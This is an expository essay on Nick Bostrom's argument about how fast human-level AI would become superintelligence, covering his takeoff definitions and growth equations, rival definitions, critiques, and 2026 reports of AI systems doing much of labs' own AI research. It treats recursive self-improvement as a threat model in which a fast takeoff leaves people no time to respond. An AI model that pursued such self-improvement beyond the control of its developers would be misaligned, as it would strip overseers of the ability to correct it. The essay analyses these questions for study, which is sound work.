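# Nick Bostrom on how fast human-level AI would become superintelligence

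## Bostrom's question and his definitions of slow, moderate and fast takeoff

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2014) asked what would happen if people built machines with more general intelligence than their own. He was then a professor of philosophy at Oxford and the director of its Future of Humanity Institute. On page 22 he defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, so a chess program doesn't qualify, however strong it is. In chapter 4, "The kinetics of an intelligence explosion", he asked how long it would take, once a machine reached roughly human ability, for some machine to be far beyond all of humanity. He called this transition the takeoff, and much of the rest of the book depends on how long it takes.

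Bostrom sharply separated the question of how fast superintelligence would follow human-level machines from the question of when those machines will arrive. Someone might expect them very late, or have no opinion about the date, and still be confident that superintelligence would follow quickly. That was close to Bostrom's own position. In the expert surveys he reported in chapter 1, the combined median estimates were a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. The respondents gave a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of that point and a 75% chance within thirty. Bostrom thought they put too little probability on human-level machines arriving late and too little on superintelligence following soon after. On page 4 he compared human-level ability to a railway station that the train would probably pass without slowing down.

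### Earlier sources

The idea was almost fifty years old by then. In 1965 I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would therefore surpass them at designing machines. It could build a better machine, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

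Others did question it. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it in a long series of blog posts, later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson began with an imaginary firm, UberTool, that keeps using its tools to improve its tools until it can suddenly dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's team, which set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better computer tools. The team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and displaced nobody. Hanson asked why a small team of AIs should do any better. Yudkowsky replied that what matters is how fast a competitor's output becomes its own input, and that Engelbart's loop was not recursive enough.

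Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, later restated the issue as a question about returns, meaning how much more intelligence a machine gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, in which each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones and the reaction doubled every two minutes. If the average had been below 1, the reaction would have died out. Doubling took two minutes only because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If the neutrons that fission releases immediately had been enough to give the same ratio, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky used the reactor as a simple case in which a small change in the rate of return determines whether a process dies out or explodes, without claiming that minds behave like uranium.

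In the 2008 debate, Hanson objected to the idea that one project would race ahead of everyone else, and he repeated the objection when he reviewed Bostrom's book. He did accept that change could be fast. Matthew Barnett (2020), in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, noted that Hanson thought AI could make the world economy double in months. Bostrom treated the two issues separately, covering speed in chapter 4 and the position of the leading project in chapter 5.

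### The four landmarks

Figure 7, on page 63 of the book, plots the capability of the most advanced machine against time. The graph has a single rising curve, and Bostrom marked four levels of capability that it may pass.

The takeoff begins at the human baseline, which is the ability of a representative adult with the information sources and technical aids available in a developed country. Bostrom fixed this baseline at its 2014 level so that it would not move if people later became more capable. The civilization baseline is higher, and is the combined intellectual ability of all humanity, also fixed at its 2014 level. The takeoff ends when the machine reaches strong superintelligence, a level vastly above the civilization baseline, though the machine may keep improving afterwards.

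These endpoints are far apart. A machine that clearly outperformed every living scientist in every field would be a superintelligence by the definition on page 22, but it could still be well below the civilization baseline, with the takeoff far from over. Measuring only until machines overtake the best individual humans therefore covers a shorter period than the one Bostrom meant.

The fourth landmark, the crossover, differs from the others because it depends on who is improving the system, not on a fixed level of ability. Past the crossover, the system does more of the work of improving itself than its developers and the rest of the world combined. In an endnote on page 273, Bostrom added that the crossover may happen gradually, as the system overtakes outside researchers on one development task after another.

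Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on the book, gave an example of an organization that uses its own products but is still far from the crossover. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its employees spend perhaps a couple of minutes a day searching, about 0.5% of their working hours, the company saves 0.05% of its working time and makes its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback is far too small to matter. To get near the crossover, Google would need products that did most of its staff's work.

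### Three speeds

Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long they last, and described each class by what people could still do while it was going on.

A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries. That leaves time to build new institutions. Governments could negotiate treaties and work out how to enforce them, universities could train new kinds of experts, and people who were losing out could organize. If one approach failed, people could try another. Bostrom concluded that most preparations made before a slow takeoff would be wasted, because better solutions would become visible along the way.

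A moderate takeoff lasts months or years. People would have some chance to respond, and could apply existing political systems, surveillance regimes or network security protocols to the problem, but they would not have time to design and deploy new ones. Bostrom expected turbulence, with laid-off workers protesting and states competing for advantage, and he thought small groups might gain influence far out of proportion to their size. A moderate takeoff might also be known only to insiders, which is hard to imagine for one that lasts decades.

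A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days. Almost nobody would have time to deliberate, and perhaps nobody would notice anything until it was too late. At the slower end of the range, someone might manage an act that was simple or planned beforehand, which Bostrom likened to opening the "nuclear suitcase". Everything else would depend on preparations already in place.

The boundaries between the classes are imprecise. A takeoff of three weeks falls between fast and moderate, and the line between "years" and "decades" is undefined. This matters little, since Bostrom offered the durations as examples ("such as months or years") and cared about how much of a response each would allow.

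### No precedent, and a prediction anyway

Bostrom conceded on page 65 that many readers will find the slow takeoff the most likely and the fast one absurd. Historical precedent supports that view. The closest parallels he could find were the Agricultural Revolution, which took centuries to millennia, and the Industrial Revolution, which took decades to centuries. He wrote that the base rate for a change of such size at the speed of a fast or moderate takeoff is zero: "it lacks precedent outside myth and religion." His one qualification, in an endnote, is that people have long accepted that a nuclear war could end the existing world order in minutes or hours.

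He could have used economic history to soften the point. Chapter 1 reports Hanson's estimates that the world economy took 224,000 years to double among hunter-gatherers, 909 years under farming and 6.3 years under industry. One more jump of similar size would bring the doubling time down to about two weeks. But Bostrom said he placed little weight on this pattern, which seems right because it rests on only two transitions. Having so few cases also weakens the zero base rate as evidence against him. Human brains drove both transitions and stayed much the same throughout, so those transitions are a poor guide to a process in which the designer itself improves.

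Having granted all this, Bostrom wrote that a slow takeoff is improbable and that a takeoff, if one occurs, "will likely be explosive." He argued that the effort going into the machine would grow and that the machine might become easier to improve around the human level. The prediction is conditional because an existential catastrophe, for instance, could prevent any takeoff. It is also broader than the word "explosive" suggests, since it covers both fast and moderate takeoffs. A transition that took four years, with the whole world watching, would fit the prediction as well as one that happened overnight.

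### The equation

To organize the argument, Bostrom wrote the speed of improvement as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, weighted by quality, so it depends on the designers' skill as well as their hours. Recalcitrance is the inverse of the system's responsiveness to that effort. When it is high, a lot of good work yields little gain. A system can therefore improve quickly because a lot of skilled effort is going into it, because it has become easy to improve, or both.

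Both quantities can change over time. Recalcitrance can fall as well as rise, even though designers usually make the easiest improvements first. Bostrom gives the example of a jigsaw puzzle. TheaWork goes quickly at first because corner and edge pieces are easy to find, then slows because the middle pieces take longer to place. Near the end it speeds up again, because few pieces and gaps are left. Someone who timed only the middle of the puzzle would therefore badly overestimate the time left.

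Bostrom called the expression "merely qualitative" until someone specifies how to quantify intelligence, design effort and recalcitrance. He noted that if we could measure the effort and the resulting rate of improvement, we could calculate recalcitrance by dividing the effort by the rate. If a laboratory doubles its effort and its system keeps improving at the same rate, recalcitrance has doubled. No observation could contradict the equation, because recalcitrance is whatever makes the two sides match. In her outline of the chapter's argument, Grace labeled this step "true by definition". Predicting whether a takeoff will be fast requires separate claims about how effort and recalcitrance behave near the human baseline, and those claims can be wrong.

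### Later writers and the word "slow"

Since 2014, other people have used Bostrom's adjectives with different definitions. Barnett counted nearly a dozen notions of takeoff in use. Some concern whether a single project gets far ahead of the others, and others concern whether progress breaks with past trends. One is based on the share of economic activity that autonomous AI systems carry out.

The most influential rival definitions came from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In a fast takeoff, this doesn't happen. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, whereas an economy growing at 3% a year takes more than two decades to double. So in Christiano's slow takeoff, the world economy grows several times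 faster than it does now, and then growth speeds up further.

The two definitions can easily give different labels to the same events. Suppose AI systems still below the human baseline spread through the economy, and world output doubles over four years as a result. A year later a machine reaches the human baseline, and eighteen months after that one reaches strong superintelligence. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's test and moderate on Bostrom's scale. If the last step took three days instead of eighteen months, the takeoff would be fast on Bostrom's scale but still slow by Christiano's test, because the four-year doubling would already have happened.

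Even the economic side of a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense can be abrupt. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, works through a case in which AI can fully replace human labor and AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within one year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output, since the total then rises from two units to four. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was only about 1% of human output, so the total roughly doubled over those four years. Ordinary human growth makes up the small shortfall, and the takeoff counts as slow because a four-year doubling came before the one-year doubling. Yet AI has grown from about 1% of world output to three-quarters of it in five years. If AI output quadrupled every year instead, the first one-year doubling would start earlier, with AI at half of human output. The total would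 have grown by only about half in the four years before, plus ordinary growth, so the takeoff would count as fast.

The opposite mismatch is also possible. In an online exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed about whether output is a good thing to measure. Yudkowsky expected regulation and bureaucracy to limit the economic effect of weaker AI systems, so that world output would stay close to its trend until a superintelligence abruptly ended the world. If he is right about the economy, a takeoff could last two years inside a laboratory. Bostrom would call that moderate, but Christiano would call it fast because no four-year doubling of output came first.

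Some people who used "slow" in the newer sense came to regret it. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes researcher Tom Davidson's model of what people had been calling slow takeoff. In that model, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and significantly superhuman systems follow within another year. This is much faster than Bostrom's slow takeoff, which lasts decades or centuries. A later LessWrong post, *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, argues that the smooth kind may well take less calendar time than the sudden kind, because AI systems would start contributing to AI research earlier. The post proposes "smooth" and "sharp" as replacements. One commenter thought any such pair too crude and preferred to name a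 starting point and an end point, then say how long it would take to get from one to the other.

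## Bostrom's case for a fast or moderate takeoff

Bostrom took the two terms of his equation in turn, first recalcitrance and then optimization power. A large enough change in either could make a takeoff quick. For example, fast enough growth in optimization power can outweigh rising recalcitrance.

### Recalcitrance near the human baseline

Bostrom first considered the routes to superintelligence that don't depend on machines, and found them slow. Better diet and schooling have diminishing returns, genetic selection has to wait for children to grow up, and extensive work to improve organizations raises humanity's total capacity by perhaps a couple of percent a year. Whole brain emulation, scanning a human brain in detail and running it as software, is more promising. The first emulation might take hundreds of scanning machines, but programmers could then improve it by editing code, so recalcitrance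 might fall sharply before rising again as the easy improvements ran out.

For AI, Bostrom considered algorithms, content and hardware separately, and found algorithms the hardest to predict. A single missing insight might delay human-level AI for years while everything else it needs becomes available. Once somebody finds that insight, the system might go directly from below human level to far above it.

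Another possibility is a system with two parts, one using specialized methods and the other reasoning generally, which always gives the better of their two answers. Suppose the specialized part performs at 100, while the general part starts at 10 and doubles every year. After three years the general part has reached only 80, so the system is still at 100. In the fourth year the general part reaches 160, and from then on the whole system's performance doubles every year. If the programmers put in the same effort throughout, recalcitrance would appear very high for three years and then drop sharply.

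Bostrom also suggested that people overestimate how much humans differ in intelligence. He quoted Yudkowsky's remark that we treat the "village idiot" and Einstein as opposite ends of the intelligence scale. On a scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees, the two are almost at the same point. An AI could improve slowly for years while everyone considered it dumb, then pass both of them within a month or so. Bostrom thought it would almost certainly take longer to build a machine as smart as the village idiot than to improve that machine until it was much smarter than any human.

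A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* objects that only the missing insight is a case of low recalcitrance, and that the other two arguments are about mistaking low recalcitrance for high. That is a fair objection to the point about Einstein, but the two-part system really would become more capable suddenly, whatever had been happening inside it. The commenter adds that a last insight rarely transforms a large project, and that someone could tell the same story about any technology. Bostrom concluded only that algorithmic recalcitrance is hard to predict and would be low in some circumstances.

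Even if algorithms were hard to improve, a system could improve by learning more. Bostrom's example began with TextRunner, a University of Washington program that extracted facts from 500 million web pages without understanding them as a person would. He imagined a distant descendant that reads about as fast but understands as much as a ten-year-old. It thinks faster than an adult and remembers more, but it knows much less, so its overall ability might be roughly human. Within a few weeks it masters everything in the Library of Congress. Bostrom called the result "at least" weakly superintelligent, a level well below the strong superintelligence that ends a takeoff. The example works only if the machine reaches human level before it has read all this material, or before it can use what it has read.

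Hardware offers a third way to improve. With more computers, a project could run more copies of its program or run it faster, though Bostrom was less sure that this would improve the quality of the program's thinking. In the short term, doubling the spending would buy about twice as many computers. A project whose system ran on a PC could scale it up thousands of times for a million dollars, but a system that already needed a supercomputer would cost far more to expand. If many projects competed for computers, prices would rise until running one more copy cost about as much as the copy could earn. Over several years, new factories would increase supply, and custom chips might multiply performance by ten or a hundred.

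Bostrom used the word "overhang" for resources that already exist when human-level AI arrives and that it could quickly put to use. In a hardware overhang, enough computers already exist to run vast numbers of copies at high speed. The internet could provide a content overhang. He thought an algorithm overhang, a stock of ready-made improvements to the program, was less likely, although he suggested in an endnote that neural networks might have been one. They needed too much computation at first, then began winning contests once graphics chips made them practical to run. An overhang is a one-time gain, so it can't sustain a takeoff by itself, but it could take a system far past the human baseline.

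### Growing effort

Bostrom expected optimization power to increase in two phases. The first begins when the system reaches the human baseline and people still do most of the work of improving it. The system's success leads researchers to work harder, more of them to join, and investors to pay for more computers. The increase could be especially large if the breakthrough surprised everyone and a small project suddenly became the center of a worldwide effort. However, some of that effort would go to competitors, and Bostrom assumed that people wouldn't already know that the system was too hard to improve.

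More money doesn't always bring faster progress. For *Superintelligence 6*, Grace checked the case of renewable energy, which she chose before she knew the results. Government funding in the rich countries rose steeply around 1980, after an oil crisis, but she found surprisingly little relationship between funding and the measures of technical progress, some of which followed almost straight lines. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance must have risen along with effort. This is only one technology, but it shows why he needed to argue about recalcitrance as well as effort.

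The second phase begins at the crossover. Bostrom divided the total effort by where it comes from:

total effort = O(system) + O(project) + O(world)

O(project) is the work of the team that owns the system. O(world) includes only outside work that actually improves this system, such as better chips or published research, so a project can contribute more than the rest of the world while employing a small fraction of the world's talent. The system passes the crossover when

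O(system) > O(project) + O(world)

After the crossover, the total effort going into improving the system grows in proportion to the system's capability, whereas before it, the same gain in capability changes the total only slightly.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, proposed a thought experiment for telling strong feedback from weak. Intel's engineers receive sealed computers from ten years in the future and use them to design chips. He guessed that chips would then double in power every seventeen months instead of every eighteen, because the engineers' computers were not what held them back. Suppose instead that the engineers are themselves software running on Intel's chips, with robots that speed up to match. If they get chips six doublings ahead, everything they do goes 64 times as fast. Computers help to make better computers in both cases, but the feedback is strong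 enough to change the shape of the growth curve only in the second.

### Two examples with numbers

In Box 4 of the book, Bostrom turned this argument into differential equations. He wrote I for the system's intelligence and chose units in which one unit of intelligence supplies one unit of effort.

In the first example, recalcitrance stays constant at k and the system does all the work of improving itself. Effort therefore equals I, and

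dI/dt = I/k

The solution is exponential growth, I = A·e^(t/k), where A is the starting level and I doubles every 0.69k. The equation doesn't set the size of k, so feedback with constant recalcitrance can produce a takeoff of any speed. Bostrom thought doublings might take only seconds if they depended on algorithms or on an overhang, and longer if they required building computers or factories. If each doubling took eighteen months, growing a thousandfold would take fifteen years.

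The second example leads to a much more dramatic result. Before the crossover, outsiders supply a constant effort c and the system doubles every eighteen months. Steady exponential growth from constant effort means that recalcitrance must be falling as 1/I, which gives dI/dt = cI, with c = ln 2/18 per month. Bostrom then assumed that recalcitrance keeps falling in the same way after the crossover, when the system's own effort is added to the outsiders':

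dI/dt = (c + I)I

The crossover comes when I = c. Counting time from there, the solution is

t = (18/ln 2) × ln(2I/(I + c)) months

Bostrom's figures are consistent with this formula. With I = 2c, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, as he wrote, and the two after that take 4.7 and 2.7 months. As I grows without limit, the fraction 2I/(I + c) approaches 2, so t approaches 18 months and the curve becomes vertical. He wrote that the system grows a thousandfold "within 17.9 months", which is slightly too early. At 17.9 months it has grown about 260-fold, and it reaches a thousandfold two days later, nineteen hours before the equation gives infinity.

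The example simplifies by ignoring the system's own work until the crossover and then counting all of it, so total effort doubles at once. If the system had contributed in proportion to its intelligence all along, the last doubling before the crossover would have taken 10.5 months instead of 18. Everything after the crossover would stay the same.

The assumption that recalcitrance falls as 1/I matters more. It means that each doubling of intelligence takes the same effort, however capable the system already is. Bostrom based it loosely on progress in software and on Moore's law, the long-running trend for computing power per dollar to double about every eighteen months. He admitted in an endnote that the chip industry had kept up its pace by spending more and hiring more people, but thought the assumption more plausible once software was included. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity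 hypothesis*, argues that the assumption rests on a misreading of the history.

### Other recalcitrance curves

Bostrom worked out only these two cases. The following generalization is not in his book, but it takes only a line of algebra. Let effort equal I, as in his first example, and let recalcitrance be k·I^p, where p describes how quickly the system gets harder to improve as it becomes more intelligent. Then

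dI/dt = I^(1−p)/k

and each doubling takes 2^p times as long as the one before. If p is below 0, every doubling is shorter than the last by a fixed proportion. Infinitely many of them then fit into a finite time, just as ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on never exceeds 1. If p is 0, all doublings take equally long and growth is exponential. If p is above 0, they get longer and growth is slower than exponential. The second example in Box 4 behaves like p = −1 once the outsiders' contribution has become negligible.

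Suppose the first doubling takes one month. Ten doublings, which make the system about a thousand times as capable, would then take the following times:

| p | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times as long | 85 years | linear |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long | 6.2 years | as time squared |
| 0.1 | 1.07 times as long | 14 months | as the tenth power of time |
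| 0 | equally long | 10 months | exponential |
| −0.5 | 0.71 times as long | 3.3 months | infinite after 3.4 months |
| −1 | half as long | 2 months | infinite after 2 months |

Growth toward infinity requires p below 0, but a moderate takeoff doesn't. Bostrom wrote that a fast or medium takeoff would be a real possibility even if recalcitrance were constant or rising slightly, and the row for p = 0.1 supports this. But the length of the first doubling matters just as much. If it took 18 months instead of one month, ten doublings at p = 0.1 would take 21 years.

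The value of p also depends on how one measures intelligence. A chess player's Elo rating, for example, is a logarithm of the player's strength, as measured by the odds of winning. A program that gains the same number of Elo points every year is improving linearly in Elo and exponentially in strength. If intelligence is measured by strength and effort equals strength, recalcitrance is constant and p is 0. If intelligence is measured by Elo rating and effort equals that rating, the same history gives p = 1. Whether machines get harder to improve as they get smarter therefore depends on the scale chosen and on how much effort a given score is assumed to supply.

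### How long the feedback takes

Both examples in Box 4 treat feedback as continuous, so that any gain in intelligence immediately speeds up the next one. In practice, someone or something has to design, build and test each improved system before it can contribute. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time this cycle takes the generation time. He shows that if the generation time stays fixed, growth can never reach infinity in finite time, because only finitely many generations fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount. For example, when growth is proportional to the square of capability, the continuous equation has a vertical asymptote, a date at which capability reaches infinity. If each generation instead adds the square of the current level, capability roughly squares every time, as in 10, 100, 10,000 and 100 million. This is still far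 faster than exponential growth, but capability remains finite at every date.

According to Ord, an asymptote requires capability to grow without bound and generation times to shrink fast enough for their total to stay finite. Times of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ of a year and so on shrink fast enough because they never add up to more than two years, whereas the total of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on grows without limit. If the times shrink fast enough, adding the same fixed amount of capability in each generation is sufficient, but no rate of improvement per generation can make up for times that shrink too slowly.

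Suppose the system in Bostrom's second example instead improves in steps three months apart, each as large as three months of growth at the rate when the step begins. Eighteen months after the crossover, when Bostrom's curve goes to infinity, the system has grown only sixfold, but by month 30 it has grown about 1,400-fold. The curve no longer has an asymptote, but the part of the takeoff after the crossover is still moderate because the delay adds about a year.

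Bostrom cited *Sustained Strong Recursion* as an example similar to his own, but in that scenario, unlike his, the generation time shrinks. The researchers run on the chips they design, so the first doubling takes eighteen months, the second nine and the third four and a half, and the total approaches three years. Yudkowsky said that the scenario wasn't remotely realistic and that physical limits would stop it before it reached infinity. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Redesigning the software tools around a model may take seconds, but training a better model takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. The quick loops change only a small part of what makes an AI better at research, so he expects their gains to run out soon unless the slower parts improve too. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up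 while the loops got shorter, settle into a rapid exponential once they could shrink no further, and then level off.

Changing the scale usually doesn't affect whether there is an asymptote. When a quantity goes to infinity by some date, so does its logarithm. The exceptions are scales with a maximum. Ord's example is a system that makes mistakes less and less often. The average time between its mistakes could go to infinity on a definite date, while the share of answers it gets right only reaches 100%.

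None of this makes a takeoff slow in Bostrom's sense. Ord points out that if AI research ran ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress, even if the growth curve kept its ordinary shape.

### Bostrom's own caveats

Bostrom offered the two examples only as illustrations. He claimed that strong feedback around the crossover tends to speed up a takeoff, and he expected growth to slow as a system approached the physical limits of computing. He thought economists' attempts to model an intelligence explosion offered useful ideas, but he doubted that they could produce authoritative forecasts.

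Bostrom also conceded that nobody knew much about recalcitrance around the human level, and that improving the software of a human-level machine might be hard. His argument about hardware was strongest for a small project, which in 2014 could have spent a thousand times more on computers. But the first machine to reach the human baseline might come from a large project that already used expensive supercomputers, after Moore's law had ended. That project could not cheaply expand its hardware, and computers would not get much cheaper within a few years. Bostrom still thought a fast or medium takeoff more likely, but he wrote that a slow one "cannot be excluded".

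## Doubts about the speed argument, and the evidence up to 2026

### Overhangs

Much of Bostrom's case for low recalcitrance near the human level depends on overhangs, such as an internet the machine has yet to read and computers the project has yet to buy. In the comments on *Superintelligence 6*, Grace asked why either would still be unused by then. She argued that a machine that reads very fast would already have read most of the internet as part of learning to read, and that if computers are cheap and helpful, the project would have been using plenty of them all along. She thought overhangs would matter hugely if AI appeared fully formed at the human level, but she expected developers to exploit every source of improvement on the way there.

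Fodor (2018), in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, made a similar point about hardware, arguing that researchers with a promising design would not spend years testing it on primitive computers and scale it up only once it was finished. He also thought Bostrom measured the wrong interval, because the speed of a takeoff depends on how long it takes to get from one version of the AI to a better one, not on whether a finished AI could absorb a library in days.

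One commenter replied to Grace that a machine below the human level might be unable to read at all, so its ability to use the material could jump. The commenter admitted that the jump itself would then need an explanation.

Grace was right about text. Developers train a language model on trillions of words, many of them from the web, so it has read more than any person could long before it can do a researcher's job. No leading model resembles Bostrom's imaginary reader, which understands text as well as a ten-year-old but hasn't yet read the Library of Congress. The hardware argument has weakened too, since the leading developers already train on very large clusters of expensive chips.

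But a finished model can be copied. Training takes far more computation than running one copy, so the chips that trained a model can run a great many copies at once. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist, puts the number of people working on frontier AI research in the thousands. Automating their work could add the equivalent of millions more. This is a hardware overhang, though developers already use part of it to run many copies of weaker models. The copies also compete for chips with the experiments they are meant to speed up.

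### How close the crossover is

Grace laid out the chapter's argument in ten steps and said she didn't think it held. In her version, recalcitrance falls or stays level when AI reaches the human level, while effort rises. Progress then either is explosive by itself or brings the system to the crossover within minutes to years. After that, effort grows with the system's ability, recalcitrance doesn't rise much, and superintelligence follows within minutes to years.

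The step she found most controversial is getting the system to the crossover. A comment under her post points out that successful projects often attract more people and money without ever contributing about as much to their own improvement as the rest of the world does. In her Google example, a 10% faster search engine sped up the next improvement by only 0.05%.

The figures for 2026 are much higher. According to GovAI, Anthropic reported that in August AI systems completed 26% of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. In *The window for action may close*, Stan (2026) cites the same paper's figure for AI's share of the code that Anthropic approved, which rose from low single digits in January 2025 to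 over 80% in May 2026.

None of these shares measures how much AI speeds up the research. If the 26% is a share of the hours people used to spend, and AI now does that part instantly, the whole job goes only 1.35 times as fast, because the other 74% still takes as long as before. Even having AI write 80% of the code could save little time if researchers spent most of their days deciding what to test and waiting for results. But the 26% leaves out the work people do with AI's help under closer supervision, which could account for much of the gain.

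METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure directly how AI assistance affects AI progress. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) describes a small team's eleven-week examination of Anthropic between August and October 2026. The team reviewed internal data on computing, staffing and model performance, including the performance of unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

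The estimate is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when one includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the strongest part of the case. Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that, with public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

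Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from METR's figures that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. If recalcitrance has stayed constant, total effort has also risen to 1.7 times what people would supply without AI. The system then contributes 0.7 units for every unit from everyone else, or about 41% of the total. Anthropic would therefore not yet have passed the crossover, which comes at a factor of 2, when the system contributes half the total.

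Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, calculates a much larger contribution in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She starts from the two ways models improve, through better software and more training compute. If the two had contributed equally and compute kept growing at its old rate, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total rate of improvement. She uses a range of two to three times.

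Software research in turn needs both labor and computers for experiments. If both matter equally, doubling or tripling the speed of research takes four to nine times as much labor, the square of the speedup. Cotra raises this to roughly ten times because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. She imagines each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

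By her figures, AI supplies about nine-tenths of the effective research labor, and the crossover has already happened. But arithmetic alone doesn't settle this, because people and AI systems work jointly.

Without researchers to choose the problems and judge the results, the AI would not continue its nine-tenths of the work at the same rate. Bostrom's formula, however, adds the contributions of the system, the project and the world as if each were independent of the others.

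Anthropic's employees informally report a speedup of about twelve times, which is close to Cotra's figure but only weakly supports it. In a May review, METR (2026) criticized an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its sample size and framing, and noted that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

### Whether recalcitrance rises

Even a system that does most of the work of improving itself could stall if each improvement were much harder than the last. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, assumes that recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, in which case growth becomes linear rather than exponential. He wrongly writes that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance, but linear growth would not be an intelligence explosion.

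Benthall also gives a reason to expect the rise. He treats prediction as essential to intelligence and lists four ways a machine could predict better. It could calculate more accurately, until its calculations are perfect. It could calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It could revise its prior, the expectations it has before seeing any data, but it can't do this intelligently because without data it has no grounds for preferring another. Finally, it could get better data, but only by interacting with the outside world. Rewriting its own code will therefore improve its predictions only up to a limit.

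These limits are real, but Benthall doesn't show that they are close. A machine could far surpass all of humanity and still calculate imperfectly. AI companies also don't rely on self-modification alone. They buy chips, gather data and run experiments to find out which designs learn best. Benthall himself calls the argument "not a decisive" one.

Economists would ask about returns. Let the return r be the number of times capability doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If S is that total, capability I grows as S^r, and a line of calculus gives

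recalcitrance ∝ I^(1/r − 1)

The exponent is the p in the earlier table, so a return above 1 means that recalcitrance falls. If effort is also proportional to capability, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last. Benthall's straight line corresponds to r = ½.

Moore's law is an example, and it shows how easily rising research effort can be misread. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists estimated in 2020 that keeping chip density doubling every two years took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. That history doesn't fit Box 4, where constant effort produces steady doublings. But density doubled about 21 times over the period while effort doubled only about four times, so r was around 5. Recalcitrance still fell, roughly as I^(−0.8) rather than Bostrom's I^(−1).

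A chip twice as dense doesn't do twice as much research, but growth in density would still speed up as long as about five doublings were enough to double the research effort. It is uncertain how much research a better product can do, and chips gave little evidence about this because people designed them.

The shortage of computers makes it harder for growth in AI software to accelerate. On Cotra's assumption that labor and experiments matter equally, doubling the labor on a fixed stock of chips raises total research input by only 41%. The return on research input then has to exceed 2, rather than 1, for AI labor alone to make growth accelerate. If research depends more strictly on experiments than Cotra assumes, extra labor may soon add almost nothing.

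Fodor made a broader version of this objection. He argued that people will do the research until machines match them, and that no science or engineering project has ever moved on a scale of days. Even after machines match people, he argued, a superintelligence would have to build prototypes and wait for physical experiments, most of which no simulation could replace. This is a strong argument against a takeoff of hours or days, which is the only kind Fodor discusses. It is much weaker against a takeoff lasting a year or two, because AI research needs fewer physical prototypes than most engineering, and AI systems have begun to do a good part of that research before matching people in general.

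METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing return that would stop progress from accelerating further, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, remains unconvinced. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a podcast episode from late November, he gives a 10–20% chance that within three years better software on a fixed pool of chips will set off a feedback loop lasting many orders of magnitude. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts that chance above 50%. He expects full automation of AI research to accelerate progress a lot, though he too is unsure how much.

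### Uneven abilities

Bostrom drew machine capability as a single curve, and it isn't clear where today's systems belong on it. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, in November 2026. Yet Erdil expected AI to manage, among other things, folding laundry with a robot at roughly human speed and beating any video game sold on Steam in 2027. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result.

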